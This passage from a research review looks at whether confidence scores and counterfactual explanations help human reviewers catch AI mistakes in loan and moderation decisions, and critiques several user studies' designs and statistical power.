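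Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, asked 94 people to predict 20 incomes and state how sure they were before seeing a model's answer. Fifty of them also saw the model's confidence in each answer. The researchers chose cases for which these scores were well calibrated. In ten cases the model's average confidence was 60% and it was right in six, and in the other ten its average confidence was 90% and it was right in nine. Showing the scores still made no significant difference to accuracy. People who saw them accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones.

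Participants made more mistakes when they had been sure of a wrong answer or unsure of a right one. This is almost inevitable, since people who disagree with a model usually keep an answer they are sure of and often give up one they doubt. Participants with a higher calibration error also showed more overreliance (a correlation of 0.34) and more underreliance (0.40). But someone who is bad at predicting incomes would tend to do badly on all three measures, so these correlations do not prove that poor calibration caused the overreliance or underreliance.

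Better evidence comes from Ma and colleagues' attempts to improve people's calibration. They tried three exercises, without a model:

- Participants imagined that their answer was wrong and named facts that favoured the other one.
- They bet coins on their answers, which the researchers later converted into money.
- They received feedback after each case on whether they had been right, overconfident or underconfident.

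Imagining the opposite and receiving feedback both brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, although they found imagining the opposite more demanding and liked it less. In another experiment, all participants saw a model's answers and confidence scores. Those whose self-confidence the researchers had calibrated made more accurate decisions than the others. Calibration reduced underreliance on the model but not overreliance. This is less useful near the threshold, where the model is wrong nearly as often as it is right.

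A lender would struggle to give such feedback on refusals, because it never sees their outcomes. Asking reviewers which facts favour the other answer would be easier to introduce, because it doesn't require outcomes.

### Can reviewers believe a language model's score?

The argument so far assumes that the score is well calibrated, but language models often give scores that are much too high. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested this on content moderation, where a model decides whether to flag text as harmful. Hu gave six general-purpose models about 200 texts from each of seven existing collections, roughly half of them harmful, and used the probability that a model assigned to its chosen answer as its confidence score. On average, the models were 94% confident and 74% accurate.

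The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by the same number, the temperature. An organisation finds the right temperature from past cases with known answers. For one of the models, Mistral-7B, it is 5.7. A confidence of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.60, and dividing by 5.7 gives 0.81, which is a confidence of 0.69. In Hu's tests on separate items, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

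The correction changes which cases count as borderline. If a moderation team sends reviewers every case with a corrected confidence below 0.60, the equivalent cut-off for Mistral-7B's original scores is 0.91. A team that applied 0.60 to the original scores would let the model decide many cases where it is barely more accurate than chance.

Temperature scaling does not change the order of the scores, so it cannot help a model that is nearly as confident in its mistakes as in its right answers. Hu tested for this problem separately by removing the least confident half of the cases, as if for human review, and measuring the model's error rate on the rest. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

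| Model | Errors in all cases | Errors in the confident half | Errors in the doubtful half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 22.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 26.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 39.7% |

OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest calibration errors of the six models, but its scores were poor at picking out its mistakes. If a team used those scores to choose half the cases for human review, the model would still be wrong on nearly one in four of the rest. Under the same split, Qwen2.5-32B would be wrong on fewer than one in twenty. No human reviewers took part, so these results cover only which cases would reach a reviewer.

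Most of the models were small and already dated by 2026, so the largest current models may do better, but their developers do not always provide the probabilities. Hu could not get them for OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini and had only the confidence that the model stated on a scale from 1 to 10. For the six main models, stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among five repeated answers was also worse than the probabilities at separating them. A lender that uses the share of approvals in ten runs as a rough score should therefore use past cases with known outcomes to check whether the model makes more mistakes when its answers are divided.

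## Do counterfactual explanations help people predict what the model will do?

A reviewer cannot tell from a confidence score how the model would respond to a different file. Suppose the reviewer discovers that the clerk earns £33,000, not £30,000. A reviewer who understands the lender's model can predict, without rerunning it, that it would still refuse her. In experiments that test this ability, people usually predict better with counterfactual explanations than with no explanation, but often only by a few percentage points, and other kinds of explanation help about as much.

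### Explaining the confidence score itself

Le and colleagues look for a change that would have made the model more or less confident without reversing its answer. The user chooses a target confidence, such as 45%. The program searches for the altered file with the smallest sum of two quantities: its distance from the original file, scaled with the MAD, and the gap between the model's new confidence and the target. The new confidence must also be on the far side of the target from the original confidence.

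In one example, the model predicts with 57.8% confidence that a married 63-year-old who works 12 hours a week in a service job earns less than $50,000. That confidence would have been 30.1% if the person had been a manager and 42.1% if they had worked in a skilled specialty.

These figures are low because Le and colleagues define confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two answers. A confidence of 57.8% means the model gives one answer a probability of 78.9% and the other 21.1%. On this scale, the clerk's refusal has a confidence of only 8% (54% minus 46%).

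This kind of explanation can reveal that the model uses a fact it perhaps should not use, such as marital status. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, describes a divorced or widowed service worker. The model predicts with 91.5% confidence that this person earns less than $50,000. If the same person had been married, its confidence in that prediction would have been 43.6%.

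The method is less suited to borderline decisions. The clerk would get the loan without her missed payment, so the program has to reject that change. It could instead report that a second missed payment would have raised the model's confidence in refusing her from 8% to 32%. A reviewer could guess from this that missed payments matter, but would not learn that removing the one on file would reverse the decision. The method is more useful far from the threshold, where there may be no single change that reverses the decision.

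### How people read the explanations

Le and colleagues tested the method on 180 people. Half worked with the income model and half with a model that predicts whether an employee will leave a company. In each half, 30 people saw explanations as tables of examples, 30 saw graphs of the model's confidence against one fact, and 30 saw no explanation. Everyone answered the same ten questions about their model. Each question described three people for whom the model gave the same answer, and participants had to pick the one it was most confident about. They gained a point for a right choice, lost two for a wrong one, and scored zero if they said they had too little information.

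Tables and graphs both significantly improved scores with both models, and did about equally well. People who saw explanations also reported more trust in the model.

The group without explanations had a very hard task because it saw no confidence figures. The other two groups could often look up the answer. For example, one question described three 25-year-olds who differed only in occupation, and the matching explanation listed the model's confidence for each occupation. The model was a logistic regression, like the lender's, so the order of the occupations by confidence is the same for everyone it predicts to earn less than $50,000. The experiment shows that people can read such a list and apply it to someone new, but it cannot show that counterfactual explanations work better than confidence scores, since nobody saw scores alone.

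Participants also explained each choice in writing, and Le and colleagues sorted the participants' errors and refusals to answer by type. The table shows the combined totals for the main types across the two models.

| What participants did | With tables | With graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed a trend across categories where there was none | 39 | 21 |
| Read a real trend backwards | 27 | 23 |
| Chose the number closest to an example, ignoring the trend | 8 | 0 |
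| Would not answer because the values lay outside the range shown | 3 | 15 |
| Would not answer because other facts about the person differed | 21 | 0 |

The false trends all came from the model that predicted whether employees would leave. Its explanations showed most categories as numbers, while the income explanations used words such as "Manager". One participant wrote that the model's confidence rose with job level, but it was highest for people at level 2.

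In another question, the employees had daily pay rates of 200, 201 and 247. The model was more confident that an employee would leave when the rate was lower, so the correct answer was 200. One participant chose 247 because it was closest to 400, the rate in the explanation's highest-confidence example.

The refusals in the last two rows are easier to defend. Extending a trend was safe here only because the model adds up points. With the credit model that favours people with two to four years in their job, anyone who extended the trend to five years would make a wrong prediction. A reviewer who does not know what kind of model the lender uses is right to be careful, and the lender can help by showing the whole range.

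The study measures how well participants understood the model, not how accurately they reviewed cases, because they never had to judge whether somebody actually earned more than $50,000 or would leave the company. Le and colleagues leave decision making to future work.

### "If" against "because"

The simplest alternative to a counterfactual explanation is a causal one, which gives a fact as the reason for the decision. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) compared the two using an app that calculates whether a person is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applies a standard formula to the person's weight, gender, drinking time and units of alcohol, and to whether they drank on a full stomach.

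The 127 participants first predicted the app's answer in 40 cases. After each prediction they saw the right answer, and two of the three groups also saw an explanation. The counterfactual group might read that Sarah would have been under the limit if she had drunk 3 units instead of 4, while the causal group might read that she was over the limit because she drank 4 units. Participants then predicted the app's answer in another 40 cases without feedback. The accuracy figures below cover both sets of cases, and the ratings are totals over eight statements.

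| Participants saw | Accuracy | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Answer only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted the app's answers significantly more accurately than the group that saw only answers, but only by about four cases in 80. The causal group's accuracy did not differ significantly from either group's. People in the causal group were much less satisfied with their explanations than people in the counterfactual group and trusted the app less, though they predicted its answers almost as well.

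Psychologists had reason to expect a larger advantage, because a counterfactual apparently makes people think about two possibilities at once, which gives them more information but also takes more effort. In *Imaginative Thought*, a review of research on counterfactual thinking, Byrne (2026) describes an experiment in which people looked at pictures while listening to a story. When they heard that if there had been roses in a shop there would have been lilies, they looked at a picture of both flowers and then, within a few hundred milliseconds, at the same picture crossed out. When the sentence was about facts ("if there are roses"), they tended to look only at the uncrossed picture.

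The difference is probably small partly because both explanations of Sarah's result name the same fact. A reviewer would phone the same card company after reading either "because of one missed payment" or "if there had been no missed payment". The counterfactual explanation also gives the point at which the decision reverses, which matters more for an income than for a single missed payment.

When people choose the fact themselves, causal and counterfactual explanations can cite different facts. In an example from Byrne's review, a drunk driver hits a man who is taking an unusual route home. People say that the drunk driver caused the crash, but that it would not have happened if the man had taken his normal route. Similarly, a lender's system could give low income as the main cause of a refusal, but say that the applicant would have been accepted without a missed payment. Warren and colleagues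 used the same fact in both kinds of explanation, so their experiment cannot show which choice of fact would help a reviewer more.

Warren and colleagues also found that people predicted the app's output better when asked to consider gender or a full stomach than when asked to consider weight, drinking time or units. Accuracy rose between the first and second halves only for gender and stomach. The rise was similar in all three groups, so it seems to come from practice and not from the explanations. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of possible values matters, because gender and stomach each had two while drinking time had 60. The cases for each fact also differed, though, and some sets may have been easier. Still, a reviewer will probably find it easier to learn how the lender's model treats a missed payment than how it treats income.

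### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) used borderline cases, with blood alcohol between 0.06% and 0.09% against a limit of 0.08%. Half of the 177 participants saw the alcohol app, and the other half saw an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The chemical app used the same numbers and rule under different names. For example, units of alcohol became pH.

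Participants saw 16 decisions with explanations, rated how helpful each explanation was, and then predicted 16 new decisions. They rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones but predicted equally well with both. Accuracy varied more by topic, at 66% for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing. The counterfactual explanations were vaguer than those a lender could give about what would reverse a decision. For example, they gave no number for how many "more units" somebody would have had to drink to be over the limit. The study had no group without explanations.

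In a second experiment, 173 participants imagined that the new cases were about themselves and chose whether to drive, or whether to handle the chemical. Their choices matched the app's answers, which were always correct, more often after counterfactual explanations than after the other form.

Judging from the midpoints of the reported confidence intervals, however, counterfactual explanations raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points in safe cases and lowered it by about 8 in unsafe ones. Celar and Byrne suggest that explanations work best when they mention the bad outcome, as a counterfactual explanation does when the real outcome is good. The same figures would appear if counterfactual explanations made people more willing to drive or handle the chemical in general. Overall accuracy rose because this willingness grew more in safe cases than in unsafe ones, but a lender would want to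 know which of its mistakes had become more common.

Byrne's review also reports that counterfactual explanations can persuade people to change their choices. Participants chose between two programmes against a disease, one that would certainly save 200 of 600 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When an AI recommended the programme they had not chosen, about a fifth to a quarter of people switched. Between a third and nearly half switched when the AI added that the programme it did not recommend would have turned out worse in earlier cases. A matching causal explanation seemed to have no such effect. Both programmes save 200 people on average and neither is the right answer, so these results measure persuasion rather than understanding. The explanation also described the results of past choices, not the effect of changing the input.

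### Predicting a model that is wrong

Celar and Byrne then reversed all the app's answers and rewrote the explanations to match, so that drinking less could put a person over the limit. New participants saw 16 of these decisions and predicted the next 16. The table compares these participants with those who had seen the correct app.

| Subject | Correct app | App that was always wrong |
|---|---|---|
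| Alcohol | 66% | 42% |
| Chemicals | 56% | 52% |

If people had mainly learned how the app behaves, they would have predicted the app that gave wrong answers about as well as the one that gave right answers. With alcohol, they kept predicting sensible answers despite 16 examples to the contrary. Much of the 66% must therefore come from what people already knew about drinking. The experiment by Warren and colleagues has the same problem. Its app was always right, so participants may have learned about alcohol rather than about the app.

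When the app was always wrong, counterfactual explanations were no more helpful than causal ones for predicting what it would do, and people no longer rated them as more helpful. Celar and Byrne acknowledge that an app that is always wrong is an extreme case, and people might be much better at predicting one with a few consistent faults.

Byrne concludes that counterfactual explanations generally help people predict what an AI will do better than no explanation, but that causal explanations help just as much. The evidence fits this conclusion, although the only comparison described here that included all three conditions found no significant benefit from causal explanations.

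### Language models' explanations of their own answers

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers yes/no questions with GPT-4's answers and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version of each question. For instance, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car. The volunteers predicted first without an explanation and later with one. The explanations were the model's step-by-step reasoning or its justification of the answer, not counterfactual explanations.

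With counterfactual explanations, people's accuracy in predicting the model's output rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth describe the gain in accuracy as modest and uneven, and practice may explain some of it, since people made their predictions without explanations first. The rise in confidence is more worrying for a review queue, because reviewers who feel sure of themselves already tend to ignore an uncertain model.

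The result depended on how the question had changed. When the new version added supporting facts, accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. When it reversed an assumption in the original, accuracy rose only from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but often did not mention the condition that had changed. One participant, unsure whether a dealer could still buy a Boeing 737, noted that the explanation held only "if all conditions align" and that a condition had just changed.

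Some explanations made predictions worse. In one case, the model's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant concluded from this that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

A self-generated counterfactual might help more because it would at least mention a change of condition. Hong and Roth did not test whether it does, and such explanations are often invalid. When they tested language models in place of human participants, the models gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. But on the questions that people had also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so its gains are a poor guide to how much a human reviewer would learn.

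### When predicting the model helps a reviewer

In a review queue, reviewers can already see the model's answer. The model correctly decides about 55 of the 100 borderline applications described at the start. A reviewer who could predict all 100 of its answers, but knew nothing else about the applicants, would also decide about 55 correctly.

It is more useful to predict how the model would respond to a corrected file, such as the clerk's with an income of £33,000. But even with explanations, people in these experiments got about a third or more of their predictions wrong, so the lender should run the corrected file through the model instead of asking reviewers to guess.

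Prediction can also help reviewers deal with a recurring fault in the model. A reviewer who has learned from the boat owner's file that the model treats every winter without income as a bad sign can expect it to refuse the owner of a beach café for the same reason. But to recognise the refusal as a mistake, she also has to know that beach cafés close in winter and that their owners plan for it.

Understanding the model does not supply that knowledge. The feature attributions in the earlier income experiment helped people understand the model but not recognise its mistakes. Celar and Byrne's participants rated the wrong app's explanations as much less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, presumably because they knew enough about drinking to notice that the explanations made no sense. A reviewer who has never dealt with seasonal businesses lacks the knowledge to notice such mistakes, as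 the people who judged the chemicals did, so he could learn to predict every winter refusal and still see nothing wrong with them.

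## Are reviewers more accurate with counterfactual explanations than with confidence scores?

There is no good evidence yet that they are. In two experiments, people made decisions with an AI's help, and some saw counterfactual explanations while others saw only confidence scores. Neither experiment found a significant difference in accuracy, although the abstract of the second says that counterfactual explanations improved it. Both experiments were too small to detect a modest benefit. Unlike the clerk's reviewer, who phones the card company, participants also had no way to check whether a fact was true.

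### Everyday questions with hand-written explanations

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asked 286 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to answer multiple-choice questions with suggestions from a virtual agent. For each question, participants read a short paragraph about an imaginary person and inferred something about that person's preferences, past actions or future decisions. They answered five practice questions, then fourteen scored ones. The agent suggested a wrong answer to five of the scored questions, so anyone who always accepted its suggestion would have scored 64%. Participants saw the right answer and their running total after each question.

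The researchers randomly assigned people to eight groups. One group saw only the agent's suggestion, and each of the others also saw one kind of explanation. In an invented example, Tom has bought a tent, a map and walking boots, and the question is where he will go on holiday. The agent suggests the mountains. The counterfactual group might read that the next most likely answer was the beach, and that the agent would have suggested it if Tom had bought a swimsuit. The group with probability scores might see a table giving the mountains 62%, the beach 25%, a city 8% and a farm 5%.

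The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, including the probabilities. When the agent's suggestion was wrong, they still wrote one that supported it. The probabilities were therefore not a real model's confidence scores, and nothing ensured that the agent was right more often when its score was higher. A well-calibrated score might have helped people more.

After the last question, participants rated the explanations by responding to 30 statements on a seven-point scale, for a total score between 30 and 210. They also rated their trust in the agent on a separate scale.

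| Participants saw | Rating of explanations | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 177 | 64.7 |
| Similar earlier cases | 172 | 66.2 |
| Sentence naming the main feature | 170 | 63.5 |
| Score for each feature | 167 | 61.8 |
| Share of experts choosing each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| Decision tree | 164 | 61.0 |
| No explanation | 158 | 63.1 |
| Probability scores | 145 | 61.3 |

People rated counterfactual explanations highest and probability scores lowest. The gap of 32 points is large, at about one point per statement or 0.92 standard deviations. Counterfactual explanations were the only kind that people rated significantly higher than no explanation. Trust did not differ significantly between groups.

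Many of the statements are about whether the participant could follow the agent's reasoning, for example step by step. A table of percentages contains no reasoning, so it was bound to get low ratings on these. A low rating does not show that the percentages were useless for choosing an answer.

The way the researchers presented the percentages also seems to have mattered. One group read a sentence giving the share of experts who had chosen each answer. People rated this 21 points higher than a probability table, which contains much the same information. About two thirds of the advantage of counterfactual explanations over the table disappeared when the percentages came in a sentence and from experts. A lender that wants its reviewers to like confidence scores could start by presenting them in sentences.

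### Ratings and right answers

Silva and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the eight groups. The groups also accepted the agent's suggestions about equally often, whether the suggestions were right or wrong, and took about the same time to finish.

People who rated the explanations more highly gave slightly more correct answers, with a correlation of 0.15. The researchers conclude that explainability improves performance, but they say they did not investigate cause and effect. Participants had watched their score rise or fall throughout the task before they rated the explanations, so those who had done well may simply have felt more generous towards the agent.

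The task also gave counterfactual explanations little chance to help by pointing to a fact to check, as they could for a reviewer. Everything in Tom's paragraph, including the swimsuit, is true by definition. An explanation could still help by naming the second most likely answer, since a participant who rejects the mountains has to choose among three others. But the probability table also shows that answer, and a reviewer who disagrees with a decision to approve or refuse a loan has only one alternative.

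### How large a benefit could the experiment have missed?

The lack of a significant difference means little if the experiment was too small to find one. With 286 people in eight groups, each group had about 36 people, who gave about 500 answers between them. To have an 80% chance of a significant result when comparing two groups, the true gap between them must be at least about

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n),

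where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of answers per group. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84, which comes from the 80% chance. If participants were right about 75% of the time, the smallest gap that the experiment could reliably detect is 7.7 percentage points.

That figure is too low because the calculation treats the 500 answers as coming from 500 different people. Some people are better at these questions than others, so fourteen answers from one person carry less information than fourteen answers from fourteen people. If the correlation between two answers from the same person is 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 13 × 0.1 = 2.3, and the smallest detectable gap grows by the square root of that, to about 12 points. Correcting for the 28 pairwise comparisons among the eight groups would raise it further.

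A much smaller gain would be valuable to a lender. If each mistake costs £5,000, four more correct decisions per 100 files would save £200 per file. By the same formula, an experiment with fourteen questions would need about 300 people in each of the two groups to detect that gain. Silva and colleagues had 36. Their result is evidence against a very large difference between counterfactual explanations and probability scores, but it is compatible with a gain that would easily pay for the explanations and with a loss of the same size.

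### Loan requests with altered applications

Cau and Spano (2025) ran a study closer to the lender's situation in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*. They asked 288 people on Prolific, another website for paid online studies, to accept or reject loan requests from a public dataset. Each request listed eleven facts, such as income and credit history. Most participants had little or no experience with loans. They practised on eight requests with feedback, then decided another eight without it, earning £0.12 for each correct decision.

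The participants were in six groups. One group had no AI help. A second saw the AI's answer, its confidence in that answer and its accuracy on test data, which was 83%. The other four groups saw all of this and an explanation as well:

- similar past applications
- feature attributions
- a rule that led to the AI's answer
- three altered versions of the application, generated by DiCE as counterfactual explanations.

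The important comparison is between the second group and the last. Both saw the confidence score, so comparing them tests whether a counterfactual explanation adds anything to it. This is more useful to a lender than choosing between the score and the explanation, because reviewers can see both.

### A confidence score that misled people

The researchers deliberately used a higher share of wrong answers than the AI usually gives, so it was right on only five of the eight requests. They also mixed right and wrong answers at each level of confidence, but the AI was right more often when its confidence was low (three of four requests) than when it was high (two of four). The table averages the results that Cau and Spano give for each request, which appear to cover the 240 participants who had AI help.

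| AI's confidence | AI was right | People agreed with the AI | People were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 84% | 54% |
| Low | 75% | 61% | 50% |
| All requests | 62.5% | 72% | 52% |

As in the earlier experiments on scores alone, participants agreed with the AI more often when its confidence score was high. Relying on the score was a mistake in this set of requests, because their final decisions were barely more accurate than a coin toss and would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer.

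This makes the experiment a poor test of a good confidence score. The scores a lender shows its reviewers should be higher when the model is more likely to be right. In this experiment, anything that made people ignore a high score could have improved their accuracy on the two requests where the AI was confident and wrong. An explanation that helped in this way might help much less alongside a well-calibrated score.

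### Did the altered applications improve accuracy?

In the main analysis, counterfactual explanations raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.39. That would take someone from 50% accuracy to about 60%, a large gain. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if there were no real effect, was 0.015. But Cau and Spano were testing several hypotheses and had decided in advance to accept only p-values below 0.01 to limit false alarms, so the effect was not significant by their standard.

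Feature attributions, which the researchers had expected to work best, did almost as well, raising the log-odds by 0.34 (p = 0.035). There is therefore little reason to think that counterfactual explanations did better.

The 0.39 also does not isolate the effect of the explanation, because Cau and Spano used the group without AI help as their baseline. It presumably combines the effects of the AI's answer, the score and the explanation. A follow-up test avoided this problem by comparing every pair of groups. It found no significant difference between any two, including between the group that saw only the AI's answer and score and the group that saw counterfactual explanations.

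The abstract nevertheless says that counterfactual explanations "enhanced overall accuracy", which the tests do not support. The discussion more carefully says that the explanations came closest to the threshold.

This experiment was also small. If the groups were of equal size, each had 48 people and 384 decisions. With accuracy near 50% and a significance level of 0.01, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about 12 percentage points, even before allowing for repeated answers by the same person. It would probably have missed a true gain of five points.

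### What happened when the AI was wrong

Cau and Spano then looked separately at requests where the AI was right and requests where it was wrong, though they had not planned this analysis as a test of their hypotheses. The coefficient was 0.87 for counterfactual explanations and −0.84 for the combination of counterfactual explanations and a correct AI.

If the model is set up in the usual way, 0.87 is the effect when the AI is wrong, and −0.84 is the adjustment for requests where it is right. The effect when the AI is right is then 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03, or practically nothing. An increase of 0.87 would raise accuracy from 20% to about 37%. On this reading, people with counterfactual explanations did better than the baseline group on requests where the AI was wrong, and about as well on the others. If the baseline is again the group without AI help, the improvement can't be attributed to the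 explanations alone.

The researchers interpret the figures differently. They suggest that counterfactual explanations encouraged people to follow the AI when it was right, but may also have sometimes confused them when it was right. These cannot both be true of the same comparison. Because there are only two possible decisions, a person is correct on these requests exactly when they agree with the AI. If agreement goes up, accuracy must go up by the same amount.

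The evidence given for the first suggestion is a coefficient of 0.98 for agreement with the AI when its answer was right. But this is probably an adjustment too. If so, it means that the explanations changed agreement more positively for right answers than for wrong ones, which would also happen if people rejected more wrong answers and accepted right ones as often as before.

Cau and Spano do not say how they coded right and wrong AI answers in the model, so this reinterpretation is probably correct but not certain. If so, the result is more encouraging than the one in the abstract, because a reviewer who accepts every right answer but never rejects a wrong one adds nothing to the system.

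Even so, the evidence is weak. The AI was wrong on only three requests, so the 48 people in the counterfactual group would have made 144 decisions about its mistakes. Perhaps one of DiCE's altered applications made the AI's mistake obvious. Three other requests might have given a different result, and recruiting more participants to judge the same three would not show this. The researchers also looked at several kinds of explanation and several outcomes, which made a chance finding more likely.

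### Why people liked one version and not the other

Participants found these counterfactual explanations harder to understand than feature attributions, whereas in Silva and colleagues' experiment, counterfactual explanations received the highest ratings. The two studies asked different questions, but the form of the explanations probably contributed more to the difference in results. Silva and colleagues' participants read a single sentence about what would have led to another answer, while those in the loan study had to compare a loan request with three altered versions of it, each with eleven entries.

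Highlighting the altered entries did not solve the problem. One participant said the explanation changed many attributes, but also found it useful for seeing which ones mattered most. A reviewer's task is much easier when the explanation says that the clerk would have got the loan without her missed payment. The ratings from the two experiments may not apply to her lender's explanation, which names one fact and comes from a real model.

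People did not seem to decide worse when they found the requests more difficult. When the AI was right, counterfactual explanations were associated with difficulty ratings about half a point lower on a seven-point scale. Cau and Spano cite a similar mismatch between ease and usefulness in work by Xuan and colleagues (2025), who found that explanations people considered easy to understand could also be more misleading. Lenders that choose the explanation reviewers prefer may therefore not choose the most useful one.

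### Low confidence and borderline cases

Four of the eight loan requests had low confidence scores, but they were not necessarily borderline. Cau and Spano called a score low if it was below the test-case median of 44.3 out of 100, so half of all requests would count as low-confidence. A lender that sent that many to a reviewer would save little work.

Cau and Spano calculated the score from epistemic uncertainty rather than from distance to the decision threshold. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, for example because the model has seen few similar cases. The boat owner's application, unlike the clerk's, has this kind of uncertainty. A counterfactual explanation might help with her file and not with his, and an average over both would hide the difference.

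The researchers found no significant evidence that any explanation worked better when the AI's confidence was low than when it was high. They had little chance of finding any, because the AI was wrong on only one low-confidence loan request. The experiment's only evidence on whether counterfactual explanations help people reject wrong low-confidence answers is 48 decisions about that request.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, later combined data from the loan experiment with data from an experiment on job applications. In the job experiment, "low confidence" meant that the model's calibrated probability for its answer was below 0.55. With two possible answers, that probability is at least 0.50, so these cases were very close to the threshold and are the nearest match to the clerk's application in any of these studies. But the researchers left the counterfactual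 group out of the analysis. They compared feature attributions, which explain the individual case, with more general descriptions of how the model decides.

On cases where the AI was right, their coefficients imply these accuracies:

| AI's confidence | General description | Feature attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 59% |
| High | 73% | 81% |

Feature attributions helped at both levels of confidence. This suggests that explaining the individual case, as a counterfactual explanation also does, can change decisions about doubtful cases. But the AI was right in all of these cases, so people could have improved simply by agreeing with it more often, and the table does not show that they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

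The reanalysis also covered 133 decisions in which the AI was wrong and had low confidence. Feature attributions seemed to make people who dislike demanding mental work copy fewer wrong answers, and people who enjoy it copy more (p = 0.041). However, the published figures conflict. The text gives copying rates between 11% and 28%, while the coefficients imply 62% to 81%. The higher figures are more plausible because 72% of participants in the original loan experiment accepted the wrong low-confidence answer. This result does not justify a lender choosing explanations to suit its reviewers' personalities, particularly since the loan experiment found no significant difference in accuracy between the two personality groups.

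### Two more comparisons

Cau and Spano also describe two studies by other researchers. In one, Wang and Yin (2022) asked people to predict whether offenders would commit another crime, and compared counterfactual explanations with three other kinds. Two of these scored the model's features in different ways, and the third showed similar past cases. Wang and Yin assessed whether each kind helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain and trust it to the right degree.

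For people who knew something about the subject, explanations that showed how much each feature contributed to the prediction met more of these aims than the other explanations did, with both simple and complex models. This is evidence against counterfactual explanations being the best kind in general, but helping somebody notice uncertainty is different from helping them decide the case.

A newer study by Chae and colleagues (2025) is more favourable. It tested several kinds of explanation in predictive process monitoring, where a model forecasts how an ongoing business process will turn out. According to Cau and Spano, counterfactual explanations improved people's performance, although people were less satisfied with them and found them less understandable. Cau and Spano see this as support for their own finding. The two studies had similar results for how people felt about the explanations,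 but less similar results for performance, since the loan experiment found no significant difference between its groups.

The result also doesn't answer the lender's question. Counterfactual explanations may improve performance compared with no explanation, or with another kind, but not compared with a confidence score. To show that they improve on confidence scores, an experiment has to include a group that sees the same scores without the explanations.

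### No experiment let people check the fact

The table lists the comparisons. Its third column matters most because ratings and measures of understanding do not show how accurate reviewers are.

| Study | What it compared | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | Counterfactual explanations with probability scores, on everyday questions | Final answers and ratings | No significant difference in accuracy; much higher ratings for counterfactual explanations |
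| Cau and Spano, loan experiment | A confidence score with and without counterfactual explanations | Final decisions and ratings | No significant difference in accuracy between the groups |
| Cau and Spano, reanalysis | Feature attributions with general descriptions of the model, at low and high confidence | Final decisions | Feature attributions better when the AI was right; counterfactual explanations not included |
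| Wang and Yin | Counterfactual explanations with three other kinds, on reoffending | Understanding, awareness of uncertainty and trust | Feature contributions met more aims |
| Chae and colleagues | Several kinds of explanation, on business processes | Task performance and satisfaction | Better performance but lower satisfaction with counterfactual explanations |

Only the reanalysis looked closely at cases near the threshold, and it did not include counterfactual explanations. In the two experiments that compared these explanations with confidence scores, participants had only the information on the screen. They could not ask for a payslip or phone a card company, and the researchers had not planted false entries for them to find. The idea that showing what would reverse a decision helps reviewers by pointing them to a fact worth checking is therefore untested.

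Without such a check, a counterfactual explanation can help reviewers only by showing them something about the model, and people with little experience of lending can rarely judge what it shows. An experiment without the phone call therefore can't measure most of the possible benefit.

The benefit may also be too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. Given the clerk's earlier figures (an 8% chance of a false entry and a corrected score of 0.58), calls about 100 files like hers would produce only about 1.3 more correct decisions. That is enough to justify the calls, but an experiment with realistic files would need more than 21,000 decisions in each group to detect it reliably, even if every decision came from a different person. Cau and Spano's groups each made about 384 decisions.

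## Do counterfactual explanations help reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Review improves decisions only when the reviewer overrules a wrong answer. In one small experiment, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when they saw counterfactual explanations, but they also rejected more of its right ones. The experiment did not compare these explanations with confidence scores. Larger experiments with doctors used other kinds of explanation, which mostly did little to stop the doctors from accepting the AI's mistakes.

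### Judging how stroke patients move

In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) recruited seven therapists, who had worked in stroke rehabilitation for almost 13 years on average, and ten students with no experience of stroke care. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth, as if to drink. They judged how far the patient could move the arm and whether the patient compensated with other joints, for example by leaning to one side. They gave one assessment from the video alone, then saw an AI's assessment with an explanation and gave a final assessment.

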